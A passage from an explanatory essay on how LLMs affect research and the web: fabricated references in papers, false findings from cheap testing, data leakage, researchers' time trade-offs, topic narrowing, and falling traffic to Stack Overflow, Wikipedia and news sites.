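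Journals did little better at catching invented references in the papers they accepted. The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references remained. The figure excludes preprints that journals rejected, some perhaps because of their references. Columbia Nursing describes another comparison by Topaz's group, in which invented references were about twice as common in medical preprints as in peer-reviewed articles. The difference could arise because reviewers filter some out or because more careful authors get published.

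Even several expert reviewers can miss invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 hallucinated references that the detection company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. Reviewers usually focus on the argument and the results, and few have time to look up 50 references.

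Alison Johnston, who co-edits a journal of political economy, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Grounded AI's chief executive said that its software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. His company sells the software, so this claim needs independent confirmation. A spokesperson for the *Science* journals said that they check references automatically and had found no fake ones in their published papers, according to ifeng.com's summary of an earlier report.

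### Clerical errors and damaged conclusions

Many invented references probably make no difference to a paper's findings. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91 per cent of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two, and that many were likely honest mistakes. Naddaf and Quill describe a case in which Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who hunts for fake papers, saw that a paper in a dental journal cited an article of his that he did not recognise. ChatGPT had garbled the details of one of his preprints. The journal corrected the reference, and one of the paper's authors said the error did not affect the conclusions.

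Topaz's team found a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were invented. In the PNAS audit, just 27 papers contained more than a third of the fabricated references. Fabricated references are especially worrying in review articles, because a review's conclusions rest on the studies it cites and doctors use reviews to write treatment guidelines. In the *Lancet* audit, the rate of fabricated references was 57 per cent higher in review articles than in other papers.

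Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly so that authors check more carefully. David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, would base the decision on what the reference supports. Resnik's approach seems fairer to authors who made a single formatting mistake, but it requires an expert to read each case, while automatic retraction takes little work. Nobody has yet measured how often an invented reference undermines a paper's conclusion. Columbia Nursing says Topaz's group is now asking experts to grade several hundred cases.

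A false reference can do harm even when the paper's conclusion still holds. Other researchers waste time looking for the cited work, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar for works that seem to exist only in other papers' reference lists. An author who checks a reference there may find the invented work listed. Developers may also train future models on papers that contain false references. The real researchers named in hallucinated references had 58.3 per cent more citations than those named in comparable genuine references, so credit goes disproportionately to people who are already prominent.

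Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, considers invented references the easy part of the problem. He is more concerned about AI-generated references that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete without being wholly made up. Checking that a cited paper exists does not show whether it supports the claim, so someone has to read it.

Checking whether references exist is also prone to error. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on 33 faulty and 71 sound references from three documents. RefChecker caught 32 of the faulty references but flagged 36 of the sound ones. At that rate, an author with 40 sound references would get about 20 false alarms. HalluCiteChecker flagged fewer sound references, 20, but missed 15 of the faulty ones. The test was small, and a tool can do better on a larger and more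 uniform collection. Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero screened over 700,000 references for one conference and sent 9,000, or 1.3 per cent, to people for checking.

Publishers could therefore quickly stop many new invented references if they screened submissions and paid someone to examine the flagged references. arXiv's suspensions give authors a reason to check their references before submitting. The existing errors will take longer to clear. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers when Topaz's team did its *Lancet* audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

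### Cheap tests and false findings

A paper whose references are all real can still report an effect that doesn't exist. Scientists commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 per cent of the time. If they test many false hypotheses, about one in twenty will pass. How far readers can trust a positive finding therefore depends on what share of the tested hypotheses were true, as Ioannidis explained in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005).

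Let *p* be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, *w* the power of the test (its chance of detecting a real effect) and *a* the threshold for significance. The share of positive findings that are true is then

*pw* / (*pw* + *a*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent threshold. They detect 80 of the true ones, and 45 of the 900 false ones pass by chance, so 64 per cent of their positive findings are true. Suppose software then makes testing so easy that they add 4,000 unlikely hypotheses, all of them false, so that only 2 per cent of the total are true. They still make the same 80 real discoveries, but they now report 245 false ones as well. The share of positive findings that are true falls to about 25 per cent, even though nobody has cheated or changed the statistical rule.

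When a test took months, scientists had good reason to save it for ideas with some support. Open health data and software that writes the analysis have weakened that reason. Anyone can download hundreds of measurements of diet, blood and health from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). An author can pick one measurement and one disease, test for a link, and have an LLM help write the paper. If there is no link, the author can try another pair without reporting the first.

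Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, found 341 papers that each used NHANES, a US health survey, to link a single factor to a health condition. An average of four such papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared between January and early October 2024. Some authors used only certain years of the survey without a clear reason, which can be a sign that they tried several selections and kept one that gave a significant result. When the researchers applied a standard correction for testing many hypotheses to 28 reported links with depression, only 13 remained significant. The other 15 may still be real, because such corrections also remove some real effects, but the evidence for them is weaker than readers would think. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and paper mills contributed to the surge, but they have not shown how much.

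False findings of this kind do more damage than most invented references, because the finding is the paper's main contribution. The main remedy is a stricter threshold for statistical significance. At a threshold of 0.1 per cent, about 91 per cent of positive findings would be true, even if only 2 per cent of the hypotheses tested were true and statistical power fell to 50 per cent. Geneticists who search the whole genome for links to disease already use a far stricter threshold. Scientists could also register their hypotheses before they see the data. Software can recognise formulaic papers and recalculate their statistics, but it cannot count the tests that an author ran and did not report.

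### Models that have already seen the answers

Scientists who use machine learning in research usually train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. The test is fair only if the model has had no information that it would lack in real use. Letting in such information is an error called data leakage, and it makes the model score better than it should.

For example, a hospital might want a model to find patients with undiagnosed high blood pressure, using records that include each patient's medicines. The model would learn that people who take blood-pressure drugs have high blood pressure, and would do very well on the test. But undiagnosed patients don't take those drugs, so the model would be of little use for finding them. Leakage can also happen when researchers divide the data into training and test sets. If each patient has several X-rays and the researchers split the images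 at random, some patients will be in both sets, and the model may recognise the patient instead of the disease.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined studies of civil war in which complex models had seemed to predict outbreaks much better than older statistical methods. Once they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared. Their list later grew to 648 papers in 30 fields. It shows how widely leakage has spread but doesn't measure how common it is, because the list grows whenever someone looks in a new field.

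In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024) tested which kinds of leakage matter by deliberately introducing them into models that predict people's traits from brain scans. Scores rose sharply when the researchers used the test data to choose which brain features to include, or let the same people appear in both training and test data. Several other kinds made little difference, and the effects were worse in small datasets. Leakage in a paper is therefore a reason to repeat the analysis, but it doesn't prove that the conclusion is wrong.

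LLMs make leakage harder to rule out. A researcher who tests one on published exam questions or medical cases may be testing its memory, because the answers could have been in its training text, which developers rarely publish. Using questions written after the model's training ended avoids most of this problem.

Automatic checks can find some leakage. Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, wrote a program that searches analysis code for common forms of it, and found many cases among more than 100,000 public files. Journals could run such a program on submissions if they required authors to share their code. The program would still miss the hospital's mistake, because the code looks the same whether or not a column lists blood-pressure drugs. Only someone who knows what the column means can tell that it gives away the answer.

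## Which questions researchers pursue, and how thoroughly

Better tools may in time stop inventing references, and programs may catch more of the mistakes in scientists' code. But even a tool that never made an error would change science, because researchers could get more done in an hour. Someone who can finish a paper in one month instead of three gives up more progress on the next paper by spending an extra week on the current one. The tool may also make some questions much easier to answer than others, which could affect what researchers choose to study.

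### What an extra week on a paper costs

*The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how LLMs affect researchers' time. The model assumes that LLMs add no errors and cost almost nothing, so any harm in it comes from saving time. The mathematics comes from biologists' work on how animals look for food. A bird picking berries finds them more slowly as a bush empties. It does best to leave when its picking rate falls below its average for the whole day, including flights between bushes. If the bushes were closer together, that average would be higher, so the bird should leave each bush with more berries left.

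In the model, a researcher starts each project without knowing its value. They spend time *s* on discovery, such as forming hypotheses and running experiments, and then learn *v*, the most the project could yield. They can then drop it and start another, or develop it for a time *t* = *a* + *b*. The required work *a* is what a paper needs to be publishable, such as figures and formatting. The discretionary work *b* improves the paper beyond that, for example through follow-up experiments or deeper statistical analysis. The researcher gains *v*·*u*(*t*), where *u*(*t*) measures thoroughness as the share of the project's possible value they obtain. This share is zero until the required work is done, then rises towards 1, with each further hour adding less.

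The researcher wants the highest average return per unit of time over many projects, written λ. This is the average gain per project divided by the average time per project, including the time spent on projects they drop. It is also what they give up by staying with the present paper, so they should stop when

*v*·*u*′(*t*) = λ,

where *u*′(*t*) is the thoroughness that a little more time would add. Better projects therefore get more work, and those below a threshold value *v*₀ are not worth developing at all.

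Speeding up any phase raises λ, because the researcher gets more done in the same time. If LLMs shorten discovery, starting again takes less time, so researchers drop a larger share of their projects and put less work into the ones they keep. If LLMs shorten the required work, researchers publish modest results that they would once have dropped, and they also develop each paper less thoroughly. Thoroughness rises only when LLMs speed up the discretionary work. An hour of that work then achieves more, which in the model always outweighs the rise in λ. In this case, the threshold for keeping a project could rise or fall.

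Duede and colleagues expect researchers to become more selective in some technical fields, where LLMs help them find the best projects quickly. In disciplines that depend on fieldwork, LLMs may mostly speed up analysis and writing, so researchers may publish a larger share of what they investigate.

### A worked example

Suppose that every project has the same value, 1, so that nobody drops any, and that thoroughness after *b* units of discretionary work is 1 − e^(−*b*). The researcher's return is then

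λ = (1 − e^(−*b*)) / (*s* + *a* + *b*),

and it is highest when e^*b* = 1 + *s* + *a* + *b*. If discovery and required work together take 2 units of time, the best choice of *b* is about 1.51, and each paper reaches about 78 per cent of its possible value. If an LLM halves those 2 units to 1, the best *b* falls to about 1.15 and thoroughness to about 68 per cent. The researcher now publishes about 63 per cent more papers in the same time, and their total value rises by about 43 per cent.

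In this example, science gains a lot even though papers become less thorough. The researcher also has little reason to lower the standard. Keeping every paper at 78 per cent would still raise total value by 40 per cent, so a small bonus for papers that met the old standard would be enough to preserve it.

The result looks worse when it includes the time reviewers and readers spend checking each paper. If that time is worth more than about 11 per cent of a project's full value, people overall would have been better off had the researcher kept to the old standard and published fewer papers. If it is worth more than about 53 per cent, they would have been better off without the tool.

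The model also assigns an unfinished paper less value than a finished one, but never negative value. In practice, authors often discover that a result is false by doing optional work, such as testing whether it holds under a different analysis. If they skip that work, the paper may mislead people, and total value could fall even as the number of papers rises.

Duede and colleagues conclude that LLMs push researchers "to do more, less well", but this depends on which work the tools speed up most. If an LLM doubled the speed of discretionary work alone, thoroughness in the example would rise from 78 to 86 per cent, even though the researcher would spend about a third less time on that work. If it doubled the speed of everything, the researcher would publish twice as many papers, each as thorough as before. Their conclusion therefore applies better to a chatbot that mainly drafts text than to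 a system that can also run the extra analyses.

The model assumes that institutions stay the same, but a new rule could change the outcome. If researchers could publish no more papers than before, they would put all the time saved into discretionary work. In the example, thoroughness would reach 92 per cent but total value would rise by only 18 per cent, so the limit would be worth having only if the burden of checking exceeded about 31 per cent of a project's full value. arXiv's limit of two submissions a month is too high to have this effect on most scientists.

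### Questions that suit the tools

The model takes the supply of projects as given. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, focus more on which projects scientists think of. Messeri is an anthropologist at Yale. Crockett is a psychologist at Princeton who also worked on the model of researchers' time. They compare science to farming. A farmer who plants a single crop works more efficiently, but one disease can destroy the whole field. Similarly, if most scientists choose questions and methods that suit AI tools, they may produce more but miss an error common to those methods.

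Messeri and Crockett cite the move to online studies in the social sciences as a precedent for how AI could change which questions researchers pursue. Questionnaires are easy to put online, so researchers began to ask people about their behaviour more often and observe it less, though nobody had to decide that observation mattered less. Messeri and Crockett expect something similar if scientists use AI to simulate human participants, because questions that depend on context or are hard to turn into numbers would benefit least. They also fear that the people whose views shape research would become less varied. A model trained mostly on the views of dominant groups might replace participants or colleagues who would have seen a problem differently.

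This narrowing could be hard to notice from inside a field. Messeri and Crockett describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists mistake the hypotheses that AI tools can test for all the hypotheses that anyone could test. A steady supply of new results would strengthen the illusion. They also describe the related mistakes of taking accurate prediction for deep understanding and believing that a tool is objective.

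Messeri and Crockett's evidence for such illusions of understanding is indirect. In several experiments, people who had searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge, and so did students who answered test questions with AI help. Scientists using AI within their own field might be harder to fool, and Messeri and Crockett list the effect of expertise as an open question. They argue that more accurate models would not remove the danger, because people would trust those models more. Competent use by each scientist would not be enough either, since a productive method tends to spread through a field anyway.

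They accept that AI is low-risk for some tasks, such as writing code that a researcher could have written without it, and that new tools have always tempted scientists to work on the same topics. But they worry about the range of tasks AI might take over and how readily scientists treat it as a colleague. Their article is an argument about what could happen, so other work is needed to establish whether the range of topics has narrowed.

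### AI papers cover less ground

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for a narrowing of scientific focus in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. They covered biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI. It found 310,957, or 0.75 per cent of the total. Most of the period came before chatbots, and the most common AI methods included older techniques for sorting data and recognising images.

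Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as other scientists and received 4.84 times as many citations. Much of this gap seems to reflect which scientists take up AI. When Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early records, those who adopted AI in their third year published 9.6 per cent more papers in their tenth year and received 24.5 per cent more citations. Even these smaller advantages would give a young scientist a good reason to use AI, whatever its effect on the field.

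To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a text model that turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. In each discipline they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random, found the centre of each group, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers, and the difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. One unusual paper can skew this measure, but AI papers were also clustered more tightly around particular problems.

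These results compare two groups of papers, so they do not show that science as a whole covers less ground than it used to. Papers that share almost any method, such as electron microscopy, might cover less ground than a random selection of other papers. Papers by AI users add to knowledge, even when they cluster, if those researchers would otherwise have written nothing, but science may have lost something if the researchers dropped other questions to write them. Hao and colleagues compared scientists' careers, but not their topics, before and after they adopted AI.

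Hao and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the clustering, that researchers use AI more on topics with plentiful data. Across topics, the share of papers using AI had almost no correlation with earlier citations or funding priorities. It did correlate with how often papers mentioned data, at 0.24 before 2015 and 0.43 since 2023. This may be partly circular, because a paper that uses AI is likely to mention its dataset. Still, the pattern fits Messeri and Crockett's argument. Hao and colleagues worry most about questions on the origins of natural phenomena, where data are bound to be scarce.

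Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cite one another 22 per cent less than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They interpret this as a sign of "lonely crowds", people who work on the same popular problem without taking notice of each other. But the pattern could also arise because scientists apply a useful tool to unrelated problems and so have no reason to cite each other. Papers citing an AI paper cover a 3.46 per cent wider range of topics than those citing a non-AI paper, which suggests that wide use explains some of the pattern.

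It is also unclear how much a narrower range of topics harms research. Across 252 subfields, Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between breadth of topics and either citations or a standard measure of how far papers displace earlier work. They take this as a sign that variety does no harm, but it also gives no evidence that narrow subfields do worse. They acknowledge that scientists who crowd onto one problem may solve it sooner and replicate each other's work.

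### Few breaks in trend since 2022

If LLMs were quickly narrowing science, the variety across all papers should have fallen faster after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They took computer science, mathematics and physics papers from arXiv, and health and life sciences papers from PubMed Central.

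Bekkerman and colleagues counted how often each paper used each word and, separately, each technical term. They then compared random pairs of papers from the same discipline and year. A pair scores 0 if the two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. The average score is the discipline's topic diversity for that year. The researchers fitted a straight line to the yearly averages and tested whether its slope changed after 2022.

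Diversity barely changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science, it fell by 0.016 over the decade on the measure based on technical terms, but the decline began long before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to the field's enthusiasm for deep learning and, later, generative AI. "Large language models" was not among the thousand most common terms in computer science in 2015, but by 2025 it ranked 21st.

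In the health and life sciences, diversity measured across all words fell more than four times as fast after 2022 as before, which seemed to show an effect of LLMs. But Bekkerman and colleagues found that the papers shared a great deal of standard text about licences, ethics approval, conflicts of interest and data availability, which publishers had been making more uniform. After the researchers removed 105 such phrases from the measure based on technical terms, most of the decline disappeared.

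The correction may also have removed some real convergence, because the 105 phrases include "datasets", "statistical analysis" and "study design", which can describe the research itself. If more medical researchers had turned to large datasets, as Hao and colleagues' account would suggest, the correction would have hidden part of that change.

The health sciences remain the most doubtful case. Even after the correction, one statistical test favoured a faster decline by about 7 to 1, but this evidence disappeared when the 2025 data were left out. Medical papers can take a long time to appear, so an effect of LLMs might only now be showing. If the effect is real, it is small, since diversity by 2025 was about 0.0014 below the earlier trend, less than a tenth of the fall in computer science over the decade. The results for the life sciences were inconclusive, and every discipline had only three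 years of data after 2022.

The same papers offer a rough check on the model's prediction that researchers will develop their work less thoroughly. In the health and life sciences, the numbers of tables, figures and references per paper grew faster after 2022. References in the health sciences, for example, went from rising by about 0.9 a year to about 2.6. In physics, papers stopped getting longer and the number of figures levelled off. Papers as a whole have therefore not become visibly thinner, but this is weak evidence against the prediction because LLMs make it easier to add references and figures without thinking harder about the result.

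### How far the findings conflict

Hao and colleagues compare papers that use AI in the research with papers that don't. Bekkerman and colleagues compare one year with another, whether or not researchers used AI. Hao and colleagues would normally count a chemist who uses ChatGPT only to polish a paper as a non-user, but that chemist is part of the change Bekkerman and colleagues are looking for. AI papers were also such a small share of the natural sciences that they could cover noticeably less ground without changing the average for all papers much. Differences in the periods studied explain less, since Hao and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at the 4.8 million papers published since 2023.

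Bekkerman and colleagues' measure of topic diversity also changes little when small subjects disappear. In a field with 100 equally popular topics that have no terms in common, two random papers are on different topics 99 per cent of the time, so the average score is 0.99. If ten topics die out and their researchers spread evenly over the rest, the score falls only to about 0.989, a smaller drop than the doubtful one in the health sciences. The distance to the farthest paper has nearly the opposite weakness, because it can shrink when a few unusual papers disappear, even if most of the field is unchanged.

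The clearest narrowing over time is in computer science, which Hao and colleagues left out of their study. Machine learning was becoming that field's main subject, so the narrowing is weak evidence of what happens when biologists or chemists use it as a tool. The narrowing could be a monoculture of the kind Messeri and Crockett fear or a sensible response to an idea that was producing results, and the similarity of papers is not enough to tell which.

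The two sets of findings are compatible. AI users in the natural sciences cluster around questions with plenty of data, but so far there is little sign that this clustering, or the use of LLMs, has narrowed whole disciplines. That could change as more scientists take up AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) points out that AI may help researchers explore ideas close to what they already know but make them less likely to explore distant ones, and that theory alone cannot determine the net effect on creativity. A better test would follow the same scientists before and after they adopt AI and record which questions they drop.

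Funders could counteract the pull towards plentiful data by paying for work on questions where data are scarce. Hao and colleagues suggest building AI systems that help scientists make new observations and run experiments, instead of mainly analysing existing data. Researchers could start spending longer on each paper as soon as committees rewarded it. A neglected subject would take longer to revive, particularly if the people who knew it had retired without training anyone.

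## Answer engines and the sites they draw on

Most people look things up on news sites, encyclopedias and forums rather than in research papers, and these sites depend on people having a reason to write for them. Advertising and subscriptions pay for journalists. Programmers who answer strangers' questions earn thanks and a reputation. Wikipedia's editors are unpaid, and the site finds new editors and donors among its readers. The money, recognition and new editors all depend on people visiting the sites, and an answer engine can make those visits unnecessary.

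### How the loop works

A company trains an LLM on a web page, usually one that is free to read, or its answer engine retrieves and summarises the page when someone asks a question. The reader gets an answer without visiting the site, which loses a little advertising income, a thank-you or a possible contributor. Some contributors then write less or stop, so later answers have less new material to draw on. The old pages remain, so the answer engine may keep working well for years on topics where the facts have not changed, and readers may not notice that contributors are leaving.

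Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site on bicycle repair gets 10,000 visits a month. Each visit brings in 2 cents from advertising, or $200 a month in total, and the owner spends $150 a month keeping the pages up to date. If 4,000 of the visits move to an answer engine that saves each reader 4 minutes, those readers save about 267 hours a month in total. But the site's income falls to $120 a month, and the owner stops updating the pages. If the outdated advice later wastes 10 minutes for each of the 10,000 readers, they lose about 1,667 hours a month.

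No single reader could have prevented this, because one visit takes the reader 4 minutes and earns the site only 2 cents. If only 2,000 visits had moved to the answer engine, the site would still have earned $160 and survived. Readers would have saved 133 hours a month, and the owner would have lost $40. The harm depends on how many visits a site loses and how close its contributors already were to giving up.

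### The collapse of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Readers vote on the answers, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares it with four similar sites whose users had less reason or opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI doesn't officially offer ChatGPT. The other two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then.

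Activity on the five sites had followed similar trends before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Six months later, Stack Overflow was getting about 25 per cent fewer posts than expected from activity on the other sites. The researchers consider this a minimum, since ChatGPT probably drew some people away from those sites too. New and expert users reduced their posting by similar amounts.

The later decline was much larger. People asked 1,336,266 questions on Stack Overflow in 2022 and 108,981 in 2025, according to counts from its public database reported by the trade news site PPC Land (2026). In July 2026 they asked 1,442, less than 1 per cent of the monthly record of 207,204 set in March 2014. The counts exclude deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably steeper.

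Stack Overflow was already in decline long before ChatGPT, with the number of new questions falling by an average of about 8 per cent a year between 2016 and 2022. This may be partly because newcomers found the site unfriendly. In a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49 per cent ran into obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained negative votes. But if the number of questions had kept falling at 8 per cent a year, there would have been about 1.04 million in 2025, nearly ten times the actual number.

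Chatbots may not account for all of that difference. Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that Stack Overflow's moderators went on strike in 2023 and that the site changed its rules on AI-generated content. The strike began after del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' data ended, so it doesn't affect their result, but it may have contributed to the later losses. The earlier decline may also have caused some of the later decline, because people have less reason to stay on a shrinking forum, where they get less help and company in return for what they give.

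Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) found in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* that, in the first year after ChatGPT's release, users who had mainly answered questions posted fewer answers, while users who had mainly asked questions posted more. The latter group's answers also became more like GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions, and question askers accepted a smaller share of them. ChatGPT may have helped more people to contribute, but they didn't fully replace experienced contributors.

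### Easy questions and private answers

One could reply that Stack Overflow lost little of value, because chatbots took over easy questions that its archive had already answered many times. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, which used an LLM, tested against human judgments, to grade 54,600 questions about Python. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT's release to 6.7 per cent three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 53.8 per cent.

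According to Knowledge at Wharton, a study by Simin Li and Neha Sharma found that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 per cent in the early months after ChatGPT's launch. Questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 per cent, or roughly 1,672 a month.

But advanced questions make up a larger share of a much smaller total. Stack Overflow received 108,563 questions in November 2022 and 3,314 in December 2025, according to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026). If the shares for Python held across the site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month to about 1,800, a less steep drop than in the total. In July 2026, the whole site received fewer questions than the monthly increase in new combinations that Li and Sharma had found.

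Chatbots probably answered many of these questions well, and faster than a forum would have, but the public lost the record of the answers. Kim and colleagues note that the community does not check a private conversation with a chatbot, and that nobody else can search for it later. If 500 programmers encounter the same bug in new software, one can ask on a forum, others can correct the first answer, and the rest can read the result. If all 500 instead ask a chatbot that gives a wrong answer, each has to discover the error alone.

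A company that runs a chatbot can learn from its users' conversations, but its rivals and the public cannot. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that this will strengthen the leading company and that future models will have less human writing to learn from. Answering easy questions on forums also gave beginners practice and a way into the community. Han and colleagues suggest that such entry points are disappearing, although many beginners may prefer a chatbot to a forum that closes their questions.

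### Wikipedia has fewer readers but no shortage of edits

Wikipedia's losses are much smaller. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts it, reported that people were viewing about 8 per cent fewer pages than in the same months of 2024. Pew Research Center cites this figure and adds that bots viewed pages more than 88 billion times in 2025. The Foundation discovered the decline only after it improved its detection of bots. According to Gizmodo, an apparent surge of readers in Brazil had turned out to be mostly bots. The Foundation blamed both social media and generative AI, so the whole decline cannot be attributed to AI.

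Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, isolated one possible cause, Google's AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries that usually appear above the links on a page of search results. In May 2024 Google made them a standard feature in the United States, which supplies about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic. It had not yet done so in Germany or France at the end of that year. The researchers therefore compared traffic to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with traffic to their German versions, and did the same with French, from December 2023 to December 2024.

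The October 2026 version of the paper estimates that AI Overviews cut search visits to English Wikipedia articles by 5.45 per cent relative to the German versions and 4.82 per cent relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month. If only American readers were affected, the fall among them would be about 13 per cent. *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, published in May 2026, cites an earlier, much higher estimate of about 15 per cent for English Wikipedia.

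Average monthly search visits to the English articles in that sample fell by 15.7 per cent after the change, but visits to the German versions used for comparison fell too, by 10.8 per cent. About two-thirds of the English decline therefore had other causes, which could include the time of year, social media and the use of chatbots instead of search engines.

It is less clear that the loss of readers has reduced editing. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) examined twelve language editions and found no evidence that ChatGPT had reduced edits or the number of editors, though views may have grown more slowly where it was available. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared articles up to six months old. After ChatGPT's launch, edits rose for articles that differed from its output but hardly changed for articles that resembled it. If ChatGPT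 caused the difference, it kept edits to the similar articles from rising.

Wikipedia's recruitment of editors had weakened earlier. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's community, reports that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the number of edits rose by 37 per cent. The article attributes the fall mainly to younger people scrolling through social media, and describes AI as only speeding it up. The Foundation has warned that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. That is plausible, since people who never open an article can't notice and correct its mistakes. But the number of edits could stay high for a long time while fewer newcomers replace the editors who leave.

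### What AI summaries do to clicks

News publishers have complained most loudly about AI Overviews, but their traffic figures also reflect many other causes. The best evidence of the effect on traffic is a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install an extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95 per cent of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

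Google produced an AI Overview for about 42 per cent of searches. In those searches, people who saw the overview clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary links, compared with 0.61 for people for whom the extension had hidden it. The overviews therefore cut clicks by about 38 per cent, which the researchers revised to 39.8 per cent in June. People did not search more often to compensate. Across all searches, clicks fell by roughly a sixth. The site in the bicycle example would survive a loss of that size.

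Even when the extension had hidden the summary, people clicked on no outside link in 54 per cent of searches. Showing the summary raised this to 72 per cent. Industry reports say that about two-thirds of Google searches now end without a click, but many of those searches would have ended that way without AI, so the figure doesn't measure how much traffic publishers have lost to it.

Google argues that visitors who click after seeing a summary are more valuable. But Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on a site or how often they left immediately. People also didn't rate the search results or the ease of finding information any higher when they saw summaries. They may have saved time without noticing, but the result gives reason to doubt that readers gain as much as in the bicycle example. The participants were active desktop users, so the figures may differ for phone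 users.

A Pew analysis of 900 American adults, described in *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025), also found fewer clicks when a summary appeared. In March 2025, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of searches with an AI summary and 15 per cent of those without. Differences between the questions may explain little of this gap, because in the experiment, searches that would have produced a summary drew almost as many clicks as other searches once the extension hid the summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which also used a panel of 900, found that people clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1 per cent of visits.

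None of these studies measured news sites separately. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a survey of leading publishers by the trade body Digital Content Next, which found that visits from Google search in eight weeks of mid-2025 were a median of 10 per cent lower than a year before. Some publishers report much larger falls. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025, and that it cut 21 per cent of its staff. But AI Overviews became standard only in the last year of that period, so they can't explain the whole loss. PPC Land also reports data from the advertising exchange Index Exchange showing that news publishers largely avoided the losses at health and education sites.

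Publishers have also been wrong about Google before. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan recall that visits to Spanish news sites fell when Google News closed in Spain, so it had been sending them readers. AI Overviews can help some sites too. Reddit, a discussion site that the summaries often cite, gained comments and commenters after they appeared. But a summary often removes the reason to click that a list of headlines gives, and most sites are cited less often than Reddit.

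### Whether payment would keep people writing

Licensing fees are a sensible remedy for news publishers, because AI companies would pay for the use of their work and the money could fund reporters' salaries. So far, these fees look small compared with advertising revenue. Reddit, whose archive is among the most valuable to AI companies, earned $36 million from licensing data in one quarter and $549 million from advertising. Agarwal and Sen add that a licence doesn't replace the subscribers and regular readers a publisher gains through visits. Most small publishers also lack the bargaining power that can get large ones a good price.

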